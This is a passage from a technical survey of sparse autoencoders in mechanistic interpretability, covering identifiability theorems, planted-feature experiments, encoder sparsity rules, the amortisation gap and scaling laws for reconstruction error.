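The theorem does not hold as stated, however. Suppose an SAE has two latents for each of d perpendicular axes, pointing in opposite directions, so that one reads the positive part of x along that axis and the other reads the negative part. These 2d latents reconstruct every activation exactly, whichever way the axes point. In a plane with three true directions, for example, four such latents have zero error, but the three true directions plus an unused latent do not. The proof shows that the average residual is zero at the proposed solution, but this doesn't imply that the squared error is minimal. Cui and colleagues are still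 right that SAEs can fail to recover the features. The problem is worse than shrinking, because an SAE with enough latents and no limit on how many may be active can reconstruct every activation perfectly without using any true direction.

Two further theorems let S approach 1, so that almost every non-zero activation contains just one feature. They also require that no two directions have a positive dot product. The ReLU then removes all interference, so the true directions reconstruct each one-feature activation with the right coefficient. Cui and colleagues also claim that this solution is unique when there are as many latents as features. The axes again provide a counterexample. If the true features are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), four latents rotated by 45° from them reconstruct each feature exactly, using two latents for each.

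The condition on dot products is also restrictive, since at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. In their synthetic test, Cui and colleagues put 200 features into 20 dimensions, five times as many as the condition permits. As S rose, each latent responded to fewer true features on average, so sparsity helped even though the condition did not hold.

Cui and colleagues propose changing the loss. At the true directions, the squared reconstruction error differs from the squared error in the coefficients by eᵀ(FᵀF − I)e, where e is the vector of coefficient errors and FᵀF − I contains the overlaps between different features. They weight the reconstruction error separately for each entry of x and aim to give less weight to entries that mix more features. They cannot observe this mixing directly, so they use low variance as a proxy for it. In the synthetic test, this reduced the coefficient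 error when S was low. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average over 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description, whether a latent will respond to new text, but it does not establish whether the latent is a true feature.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder E and the decoder D to be different matrices. They too assume non-negative, independent features with S close to 1, and they require small overlaps between directions. They approximate the reconstruction loss by a sum in which each feature appears alone:

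L ≈ Σ w_i ‖f_i − D σ(E f_i)‖².

Here σ is the non-linear function, and w_i depends on how often and how strongly feature i occurs by itself. The error of this approximation is of order (1 − S)², but that expression omits a factor that grows with the number of features. In practice, activations with two or more features must be rare, so m(1 − S), the average number of active features, must be small.

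The true directions bring this loss close to zero, but other dictionaries can too. Tang and colleagues prove that the loss is exactly zero whenever the SAE reproduces each f_i on its own, and note that some dictionaries do this without containing any true feature. The rotated latents are one example. The SAE could not use the rotated latents if only one latent could be active at a time, because each f_i would need its own latent. Such solutions become possible again when the limit on active latents is higher than the number of features present.

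Training can also get stuck at a solution with a higher loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features in which one latent responds to both and decodes each as their average, while the second latent is permanently inactive, or "dead". With this activation pattern, changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce the error. They prove that similar solutions exist for a wide range of patterns in which one latent responds to several features. Restarting dead latents can help training get past these solutions. It lowered the final loss of an SAE they trained on Llama 3.1 8B, though a lower loss is not evidence that the SAE recovered the features.

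### Tests with planted features

Early evidence that SAEs can find true directions came from an experiment by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, which they described in 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained an SAE with a penalty on the sum of its coefficients, then found the most similar learned direction for each true one.

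The SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of penalties. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true one also worked, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the directions poorly, as expected from the example with the axes.

The researchers looked for other signs of a good penalty weight and dictionary size that they could use on real networks. In the artificial data, recovery was high where both the reconstruction error and the penalty term stayed roughly flat as the penalty's weight increased. Dead latents appeared when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The researchers also proposed comparing dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Results from a small language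 model looked so different from those on artificial data that Conjecture called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

The experiment shows that features can be recovered despite some correlation between them, but it had only two features per dimension. Tang and colleagues' benchmark has even fewer, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active 1% of the time, so an activation contains ten on average, and only about 0.04% of activations contain exactly one. This is far outside the range where their approximate loss is accurate. Even so, an SAE that keeps only its k largest coefficients (a Top-k SAE) recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

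On the same data, a standard ReLU SAE recovered none at that threshold. Its best matches had an average similarity of 0.205, not much better than the roughly 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would reach. The theorems treat both kinds of SAE alike, so they can't explain the difference. Tang and colleagues also tried fixing some latents to known true directions, which they call feature anchoring. This increased the Top-k SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%. For real networks, they suggest using the average activation of a labelled class as an anchor, which requires knowing in advance what to look for.

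In a smaller test by Wang and colleagues, Top-k SAEs did much worse. The data were 100,000 activations built from 100 features in 80 dimensions, with exactly five features active at a time. After learned directions were matched to true ones, their cosine similarity averaged only 0.479. An ordered SAE, which trains the early latents to reconstruct as much as they can without the later ones, reached 0.814. It also had less than a third of the reconstruction error, so the standard SAE had missed a better fit. The standard SAE's failure therefore looks more like a training problem than a case of several dictionaries fitting equally well. However, Wang and colleagues found the lower error surprising, and in another synthetic test the ordered SAE had a higher error than the standard ones. In the test with 3,200 planted features mentioned earlier, an SAE found only three, which is another reason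 not to generalise from the successes.

### Which assumptions can we check?

On a real network, we can check the assumptions about the SAE itself. Many SAEs have biases or a separate decoder, so the theorems of Cui and colleagues do not apply to them directly. We can also see that the fit is not exact, so Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, in the form given here, does not cover real activations.

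Assumptions about the true features are much harder to check. We can compute the coherence of a learned dictionary, but the rotated latents have exactly the same coherence as the true features they replace. Counting how often two latents are active together is little help if each latent already mixes several features. For properties that people can label, such as the language of a text, we can measure co-occurrence directly and add examples where one property appears without the other, but this helps only with properties we already suspect are there.

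We cannot count the true features in an activation, because an SAE's L0 depends on how we train it. Still, one feature per activation seems implausible for language, where a single token can be a verb, belong to a Spanish sentence and appear in a legal document. So the SAE theorems that rely on extreme sparsity probably do not describe language models well.

Agreement between training runs is easier to measure than recovery, because it doesn't require knowing the true features. If the activations allowed only one dictionary and training always found it, every run would give the same result. But agreement can overstate recovery. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, standard SAEs from different runs had an average similarity of 0.572 to one another but 0.479 to the true dictionary.

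## How the coefficients are computed, and what the shortcut costs

Even with a perfect dictionary, we have to compute the coefficients for each new activation. Once we have chosen the k directions, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, but choosing them is hard. With 4,096 directions and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible choices. Finding the best k-term sum is NP-hard, as is finding the sparsest exact code, so practical methods use less computation and sometimes miss the best sum.

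### Two ways to search

*Matching pursuit*, which Mallat and Zhang proposed in 1993, chooses one direction at a time. It computes the dot product of the activation with every direction, picks the direction with the largest dot product, and uses that value as the coefficient. It then subtracts the chosen direction, multiplied by its coefficient, from the activation and repeats these steps on the residual.

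For x = (0.9, 0.1) and the three directions at 120°, the dot products are 0.9, −0.363 and −0.537. The first step picks f_1 with coefficient 0.9 and leaves the residual (0, 0.1). If coefficients can't be negative, the second step picks f_2 with coefficient 0.087, which halves the length of the residual. The third step returns to f_1 and raises its coefficient to 0.943. Further steps keep halving the residual, and the coefficients approach the exact answer, 0.958 and 0.115. Orthogonal matching pursuit reaches that answer in two steps because it refits the coefficients after each pick.

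Both versions are greedy, so an early mistake can use up one of the k terms. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1)/3, and x = (1, 1, 0). The first two directions sum to x, but the third has the largest dot product with x (1.33, compared with 1 for each of the others), so matching pursuit picks it first. After two steps, even the orthogonal version misses 10% of the squared length of x.

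*ISTA*, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the coefficients at once. For non-negative coefficients, it minimises ‖x − Σ a_i f_i‖² + λ Σ a_i, where the number λ sets how heavily large coefficients count against a solution. It starts with all coefficients at zero. In each round it computes the current residual r and updates every coefficient by the rule

a_i ← ReLU(a_i + f_i · r − λ/2).

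Large dictionaries need smaller steps, which scale down the two added terms. In the triangle with λ = 0.02, the first round gives f_1 a coefficient of 0.89 and the other two directions zero. A single round would miss f_2 because interference from f_1 makes the dot product of f_2 with x negative. By the second round, most of f_1 is gone from the residual, the dot product with f_2 has risen to 0.082, and f_2 gets a coefficient of 0.072.

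### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE performs only one such round. Its encoder computes

a_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i),

and its decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ a_i f_i. If e_i were equal to f_i, c_i were −λ/2 and b were zero, the encoder would match the first round of ISTA exactly. Training is free to choose other values, so e_i can point away from f_i to avoid some of the interference. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

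‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i,

averaged over many activations. The second term is the *L1 penalty*.

With a million latents and 4,096 dimensions, the encoder needs about 4 billion multiplications per activation, while plain matching pursuit needs that many for every term it adds. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE as *amortised* inference, meaning that training produces a single function that computes the coefficients for any activation without a new search.

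Bricken and colleagues tried several classic search methods before choosing the SAE, which they call a weak dictionary learning algorithm. They chose it partly because it scales easily to billions of activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that are present in the activation but that the network itself cannot extract. The SAE's encoder has nearly the same form as a layer of the network, so it should be about as good as the network at extracting features.

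This argument applies when we want to know what the network can respond to, because the weak encoder is then a reasonable stand-in for the next layer. A stronger search is still an advantage for finding which features an activation was built from. The weak encoder is a better stand-in in the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, where little computation follows the activations, than in a deep model, where many later layers can process the same activation. The encoder also isn't specifically trained to detect the same features as the next layer.

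### Shrinkage, and the rules that avoid it

The L1 penalty makes codes sparse, but it also makes the remaining coefficients too small. Consider one feature on its own, with true coefficient x. The loss is (x − a)² + λa, and its derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ. This is zero at

a = x − λ/2.

With λ = 0.2, the best output for a true coefficient of 1 is 0.9. The error adds 0.01 to the loss, but the smaller coefficient reduces the penalty by 0.02. This *shrinkage* subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their value. A true coefficient of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero.

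Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained at OpenAI. They kept the active latents chosen by the encoder and searched for the coefficients that gave the lowest reconstruction error. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these coefficients tended to be larger than the encoder's, as the formula predicts.

Wright and Sharkey (2024) correct the coefficients afterwards by fine-tuning a scaling factor for each latent. The other remedies change how the SAE enforces sparsity.

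*TopK* keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. The loss is only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the remaining coefficients. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the refined coefficients of TopK SAEs were no larger on average than the original ones. TopK also lets researchers set L0 directly instead of tuning λ. But every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues consider "likely suboptimal". *BatchTopK*, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, instead keeps the k × B largest outputs across a batch of B activations, so one activation can use more latents than another while the average stays at k.

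*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold θ_i. Outputs above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) defines the penalty as λ times the number of active latents, so it doesn't depend on the size of their coefficients. In the one-feature example with λ = 0.2, keeping the correct coefficient adds 0.2 to the loss, and dropping the feature adds x². The loss is therefore lowest when any coefficient above √0.2, about 0.45, keeps its full value and the others are set to zero. For example, a coefficient of 1 stays at 1, while a coefficient of 0.3 becomes 0.

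The number of active latents changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) solves this with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient. Gated SAEs instead split the encoder into one part that selects the active latents and another that estimates their coefficients, and the L1 penalty affects only the first part.

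| Rule | Latents that stay active | Sparsity penalty | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Output above zero | Sum of coefficients | Varies |
| TopK | The k largest | None | k |
| BatchTopK | The k × B largest in a batch of B | None | Varies, k on average |
| JumpReLU | Output above a learned threshold | Number of active latents | Varies |
| Gated | Those that the gate selects | L1 on the gate only | Varies |

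Gao and colleagues found that, at a given L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and an earlier relative of JumpReLU, and about as well as gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that JumpReLU reconstructed activations on Google's Gemma 2 9B better than the other SAEs they tested, including gated and TopK SAEs. Shrinkage is only part of the reason ReLU does worse. Gao and colleagues closed only part of the gap to TopK by refining the coefficients of their ReLU SAEs, so those SAEs must also have had worse directions or used worse sets of latents.

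TopK SAEs can also depend too heavily on the k used in training. Allowing slightly more latents at test time lowered the error, but allowing many more raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues fixed this by training on a weighted sum of the losses for k and 4k, which slightly reduced accuracy at k itself.

### Which concepts can a latent pick out?

The choice of rule also affects which inputs can activate a latent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, study this using a latent's *receptive field*, the set of activations for which its coefficient is above zero. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is active only if it is among the k largest, so its receptive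 field also depends on the other latents. This receptive field is made up of pyramid-shaped regions, which suit concepts that lie at different angles. Because k is fixed, TopK also suits concepts that all need the same number of directions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in the plane, each representing a concept. Some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but never got above 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents could activate on regions with more flexible shapes but still didn't capture the inseparable cluster well.

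A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of directions. The other rules used more latents for clusters with more directions.

The team then designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. It compares an activation with learned points by distance, and its non-negative coefficients always add up to 1. Its best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most specific latents for each of the ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, including tench and French horn.

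These results show that different SAEs can find different things in the same activations. They are weaker evidence against the sparse-sum model because the tests used concepts that exclude one another. A cluster is a region of activation space, whereas a feature in the sparse sum is a direction that can be added to many others. SpaDE's coefficients describe where an activation lies among the learned points. Because the coefficients sum to a fixed total, they cannot all grow when every feature becomes stronger.

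### The amortisation gap

An SAE can have the right dictionary and still compute the wrong coefficients. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the best sparse coefficients for the same dictionary, so it measures the error that comes from the encoder alone. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap cannot be zero if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together.

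This simplified version of the proof omits biases. Suppose the encoder computes every code correctly. When only feature i is present, with strength 1, latent i must output 1, so e_i · f_i = 1. When features i and j are both present with strength 1, latent i must still output 1, so e_i · f_i + e_i · f_j = 1, and therefore e_i · f_j = 0. This holds for every pair, so the m × m table of dot products e_i · f_j has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which gives it rank m. This is a contradiction because the table's rank can be at most d, which is less than m, as in the lower-bound proof of Garg and colleagues.

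The argument also covers TopK and JumpReLU, because both pass on the values of active latents unchanged. However, it is a worst-case result about exact recovery, so it shows that the encoder gets some codes wrong but not how many or by how much. In the earlier example with a million features, the coefficient of an active feature came out as 1 ± 0.124. A least-squares refit could remove that error once the right latents were known.

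To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

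The second experiment isolates the encoder best, because every method used the true dictionary. Networks with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. A search that started from the SAE's codes and improved them separately for each input scored highest.

Sparse coding searches for coefficients throughout training. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, it scored over 10% higher than the others, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's. Searching for better coefficients only after training an SAE gave roughly the same score as the SAE. This suggests that the weak encoder had already harmed the dictionary, although O'Neill and colleagues say that a better search algorithm might have scored higher.

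O'Neill and colleagues also trained 16,896 latents on activations from GPT-2 small, which have 768 entries. An encoder with one hidden layer had an error of 0.055 with about 31 active latents, compared with 0.061 and 36 for a ReLU SAE. Its latents were also easier to describe, with a median F1 score of 0.83 in an automatic interpretability test with GPT-4o, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which they think was probably because of poor training.

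They argue that an activation in a deep network results from many rounds of computation, so limiting the encoder to a single step is too strict. Their results weaken the fear that a stronger encoder must produce unnatural features. But a latent that is easy to describe may still play no part in the network's computation, so Bricken and colleagues' worry remains. They also left TopK and JumpReLU SAEs out of the comparison, and better search helped much less on SAEs for Gemma models, as described in a later section.

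### Changing the encoder and the dictionary

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello try to make SAEs more consistent from one training run to the next. They first show that a stable dictionary isn't enough. Their proof uses a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two slanted directions in the same plane, much like the rival pairs in the previous section. Either pair can express any activation in that plane exactly, so two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still use different latents.

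They make three changes to the TopK SAE. The first, *AbsTopK*, keeps the k largest outputs in absolute value, so coefficients can be negative and one latent can cover two opposite directions. The second adds a penalty on overlap. For each activation, it takes the directions with the 2k largest encoder outputs, adds up the squared dot products between them and divides by 2k. This is a practical substitute for the restricted isometry property, which is infeasible to check for every combination of directions. The third change repeats the encoder step five times:

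a ← AbsTopK(S a + W(x − b)).

This is a learned version of ISTA, an idea from Gregor and LeCun (2010). In each round, the matrix S corrects for interference between latents that were active in the previous round.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct well, their jointly active directions overlap little, and features occur in varied enough combinations. While checking the proof in the formal language Lean, they found one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

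The experiments used 4,096 latents, 768 dimensions and k = 40. In the table, agreement is the number of latents active in both training runs, divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic results use random, independent directions. The real activations come from Pythia-160M.

| SAE | Error, synthetic | Agreement, synthetic | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
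| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| Overlap penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

The amortisation gap is clear in the synthetic data. With AbsTopK, the dictionaries from different runs were very similar (average cosine similarity 0.935). When Nelson and colleagues ran orthogonal matching pursuit on those dictionaries, the codes had an agreement of 0.914, compared with only 0.487 for the SAE's own encoder. The five-step encoder closed this gap. However, part of AbsTopK's advantage over TopK came from the data, because about half of the true coefficients were negative and a TopK latent outputs only positive ones.

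On Pythia, no version improved both the error and the agreement. The overlap penalty reduced the overlap measure from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for random directions, but it lowered agreement compared with AbsTopK alone. The five-step encoder reduced the error by 11% compared with TopK, but agreement between runs on which latents were active fell slightly. On DINOv2, the five-step encoder again had the lowest error and the lowest agreement.

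At this size, the extra steps only lengthen training on Pythia from about four hours to about five. They could require much more compute in larger SAEs. If S is a full matrix, it has about 17 million entries for 4,096 latents but a trillion for a million latents.

A better search did not make the codes more consistent on real activations either. For all four SAEs, on both Pythia and DINOv2, codes from orthogonal matching pursuit agreed less between runs than the encoder's codes did. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies mostly in how SAEs are trained, though they allow that the SAEs may have been too small.

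## The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy

Most of the comparisons so far were between dictionaries or encoders at a fixed k, the number of active latents. For a fixed dictionary, the best achievable error falls as k increases. At k = 0 only the offset b remains, so the FVU is 1 when b is the average activation. Adding a term never raises the best achievable error, and d independent directions bring it to zero. Enlarging the dictionary lowers the curve of error against k, because the larger dictionary can contain the smaller one and has more directions close to any given activation.

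Most papers treat the choice of k, the number of features in each sum, as a preference between accuracy and short, readable sums. This makes it easy to overlook how much a given level of explained variance matters and whether some values of k give wrong features.

### What noise would score

A sum of a few terms can explain some of the variance in data with no sparse structure at all. Suppose x consists of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the dictionary is the 4,096 coordinate axes, with coefficients of either sign. The best sum with k = 64 keeps the 64 entries that are largest in absolute value. That is one entry in 64, so we keep the entries beyond t ≈ 2.42 in either direction. Their share of the variance is

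2tφ(t) + 2Q(t) ≈ 0.104 + 0.016 = 0.12,

where φ is the Gaussian density and Q(t) is the probability that one entry exceeds t. So 1.6% of the coordinates explain about 12% of the variance of pure noise.

This baseline depends mainly on the ratio of k to d. It is about 40% for 65 of 768 coordinates and for 200 of 2,304. Both ratios occur in SAEs discussed below.

A larger dictionary raises the baseline too. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, picking the 64 that have the largest dot products with x and refitting their coefficients explains about 21% of the same noise. For a similar reason, Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, because more latents mean a "looser information bottleneck".

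Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose the data are still Gaussian, but the variances along 4,096 perpendicular directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The 64 directions with the largest variances then account for 53% of the total, even though the same 64 are used for every activation. Explaining 60% of the variance at k = 64 would therefore be unremarkable for this noise, though it would be impressive for noise that varies equally in all directions. The fairest baseline is noise with the same covariance as the activations, or at least a reconstruction from the activations' first k principal components.

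### The scaling law for GPT-4

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how the curve moves with dictionary size by training TopK SAEs on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They centred each activation and scaled it to length 1, so their loss L is an FVU for rescaled activations. With n for the dictionary size (m elsewhere) and natural logarithms, they fitted

L(n,k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k),

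where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The first term is the part of the error that a larger dictionary reduces. It equals exp(α + β_k log k) times n to the power −(0.017 + 0.042 log k), so for any fixed k it is a power law in n. The constant α sets its overall size. At k = 32 the exponent is 0.163, and doubling the dictionary removes 11% of this term. At k = 128 the exponent is 0.221, and doubling removes 14%. The exponent grows with k because of the interaction constant γ, which means that extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once.

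When the dictionary has more than about 490 latents, raising k lowers the first term, because the negative γ log n outweighs the positive β_k. At 131,072 latents, doubling k lowers the first term by about 15%.

The second term, exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k), does not contain n and is the floor that the fitted error approaches as the dictionary grows. It equals 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128. The table gives the FVU that the law predicts.

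| Latents (n) | FVU at k = 32 | FVU at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Moving down the table takes many more latents and much more compute. At k = 32, halving the first term takes about 71 times as many latents. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as n^0.65, and the encoder's compute per token grows in proportion to n. Together, these trends imply that the halving takes over a thousand times the compute. At k = 128, it takes 23 times as many latents and about 180 times the compute.

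### Is the floor real?

Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, because an unlimited dictionary, like the list-of-data dictionary described earlier, can reconstruct anything with a single latent. They call such a dictionary "completely structureless and uninteresting", but it shows that the true minimum error is zero for every k. They added the floor because the law fitted much better with it.

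Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured ones improves too slowly to show up in the fit. They trained SAEs with k = 32 on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, and the error fell as n to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same dimension. Random directions chosen by their dot products, as in the baseline above, give nearly the same rate for noise, about −0.05 near 32,768 latents. With an exponent of 0.04, growing the dictionary from 32,768 to 16.8 million latents lowers the error by only 22%, and halving the error takes about 33 million times as many latents. A decline this slow would be hard to distinguish from a floor over the range of dictionary sizes anyone can train. Curved structure in the activations is another possible cause,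 which a later section discusses.

Gao and colleagues also restrict the law to small k, because its floor falls by only 6% with each doubling of k, whereas the true error must reach zero by the time k reaches d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the trends began to change at k = 256 and clearly broke down at k = 512. Many latents were then active on a large share of tokens, much like principal components, and adding latents barely reduced the error.

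The numbers are also specific to the setting, and the fitted constants describe one layer of one model. All the text came in 64-token pieces, and later tokens were harder to reconstruct, so longer contexts might give higher errors. Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

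### Other layers and newer models

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to see how much it depends on the layer. They used 844 JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to distinguish a floor from a shallow slope, so they first fitted the law without a floor.

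The exponent for dictionary size was high near the input, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the network. At that peak, with k = 50, it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 law's 0.181. Gao and colleagues' layer may therefore be one where larger dictionaries help unusually much, in which case extrapolating from it would be too optimistic for the middle of a network. A floor could be fitted at only six layers, and it differed between them. Training budgets also differed between SAE sizes, so these exponents describe the released SAEs and not what full training would achieve.

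In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at target L0s of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had little effect on explained variance, but the higher L0 usually brought the language model's loss closer to normal when the reconstruction replaced the activation. For the same doubling, the GPT-4 law also predicts a small gain in explained variance, from 55% to 58% at 16,384 latents.

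The larger Qwen3 dictionary had unusually low explained variance in one place, the layer 2 attention output, at both L0s. He and colleagues suggest that the extra latents there mainly made the features more fragmented and the training harder. If the smaller dictionary did better, limited capacity can't be the reason, because a dictionary of 65,000 latents could include all 16,000 from the smaller one and leave the rest unused.

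The survey by Shi and colleagues cites an explained variance of at least 65% for three dictionaries that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It also cites a fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in which the FVU is 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317). The 0.186 is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, although it happens to be close to the GPT-4 floor. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) quotes 93% for a public SAE on GPT-2 small. The table collects these figures and marks the percentages calculated from a fitted law.

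| Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Explained variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 25,000 | 65 | 93% | Ayonrinde and colleagues |
| GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16.8 million | 128 | 77% (law) | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Three sizes | – | At least 65% | Shi and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | – | 69% (law) | Shi and colleagues |
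| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1,048,576 | – | 78% (law) | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, every layer | About 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 | "Consistently substantial" at most layers | He and colleagues |

We cannot rank the SAEs from these rows, because placing an explained variance on the curve requires an L0, and because the figures also depend on how each team treats unusually long activations. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation of the first token in a text is more than ten times as long as the others. If it were exactly ten times as long, it would account for 44% of the total squared length of the activations in a 128-token sequence. Gao and colleagues report that first tokens are very easy to reconstruct, so including them at full length makes an SAE look better. Scaling every activation to length 1, as they did, removes most of this effect.

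Papers also measure error differently. Zaher and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, which gives a smaller number than the FVU when the average activation is far from zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) divides the length of the error by the length of the activation without squaring either, so an error of 0.3 on its scale is 0.09 when squared.

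### The best fit at the wrong k

When k is smaller than the number of features actually present, pursuing a low reconstruction error can prevent recovery of the true features.

Suppose two perpendicular features, f_1 and f_2, each have strength 1 when present, and three kinds of activation are equally common: f_1 alone, f_2 alone, and both together. The offset is zero, and the dictionary has two directions, only one of which may be active for each activation. The true dictionary, whose directions are f_1 and f_2, reconstructs the single features exactly but loses one feature when both are present. That gives a squared error of 1 in a third of cases, so the average squared error is 1/3.

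If we tilt the second direction towards f_1 by an angle θ, it becomes (sin θ, cos θ), and the SAE can use it both for f_2 alone and for the pair. The error on f_2 alone rises from 0 to sin²θ, while the error on the pair falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. For a small tilt, the increase is about θ² and the decrease is about 2θ, so the total error falls. The best angle is about 32°, where the two errors are 0.276 and 0.106. The average over all three kinds is 0.127, well under half the error of the true dictionary.

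Allowing two active latents reverses the ranking. The true dictionary then has no error, while the tilted one still has an average error of 0.092, because reconstructing f_2 alone would require a negative amount of f_1.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found the same effect in trained SAEs. The smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature, f_0, tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f_0. In a version where f_0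 tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative.

The sign makes sense if a latent partly compensates for a feature that the SAE has no room to represent. The offset can already supply the average amount of f_0. When another feature is present, the expected amount of f_0 is above that average if the two features are positively correlated and below it if they are negatively correlated, so adding the difference to the active latent reduces the error. Negative correlations are common in language. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a latent for French poetry to contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Turning up such a latent to steer a model would change several concepts at once, which they suspect is one reason steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results.

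A larger test had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The SAE learned the true features when its L0 was 11. When its L0 was 5, every latent mixed features together, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will leave it even if it starts there.

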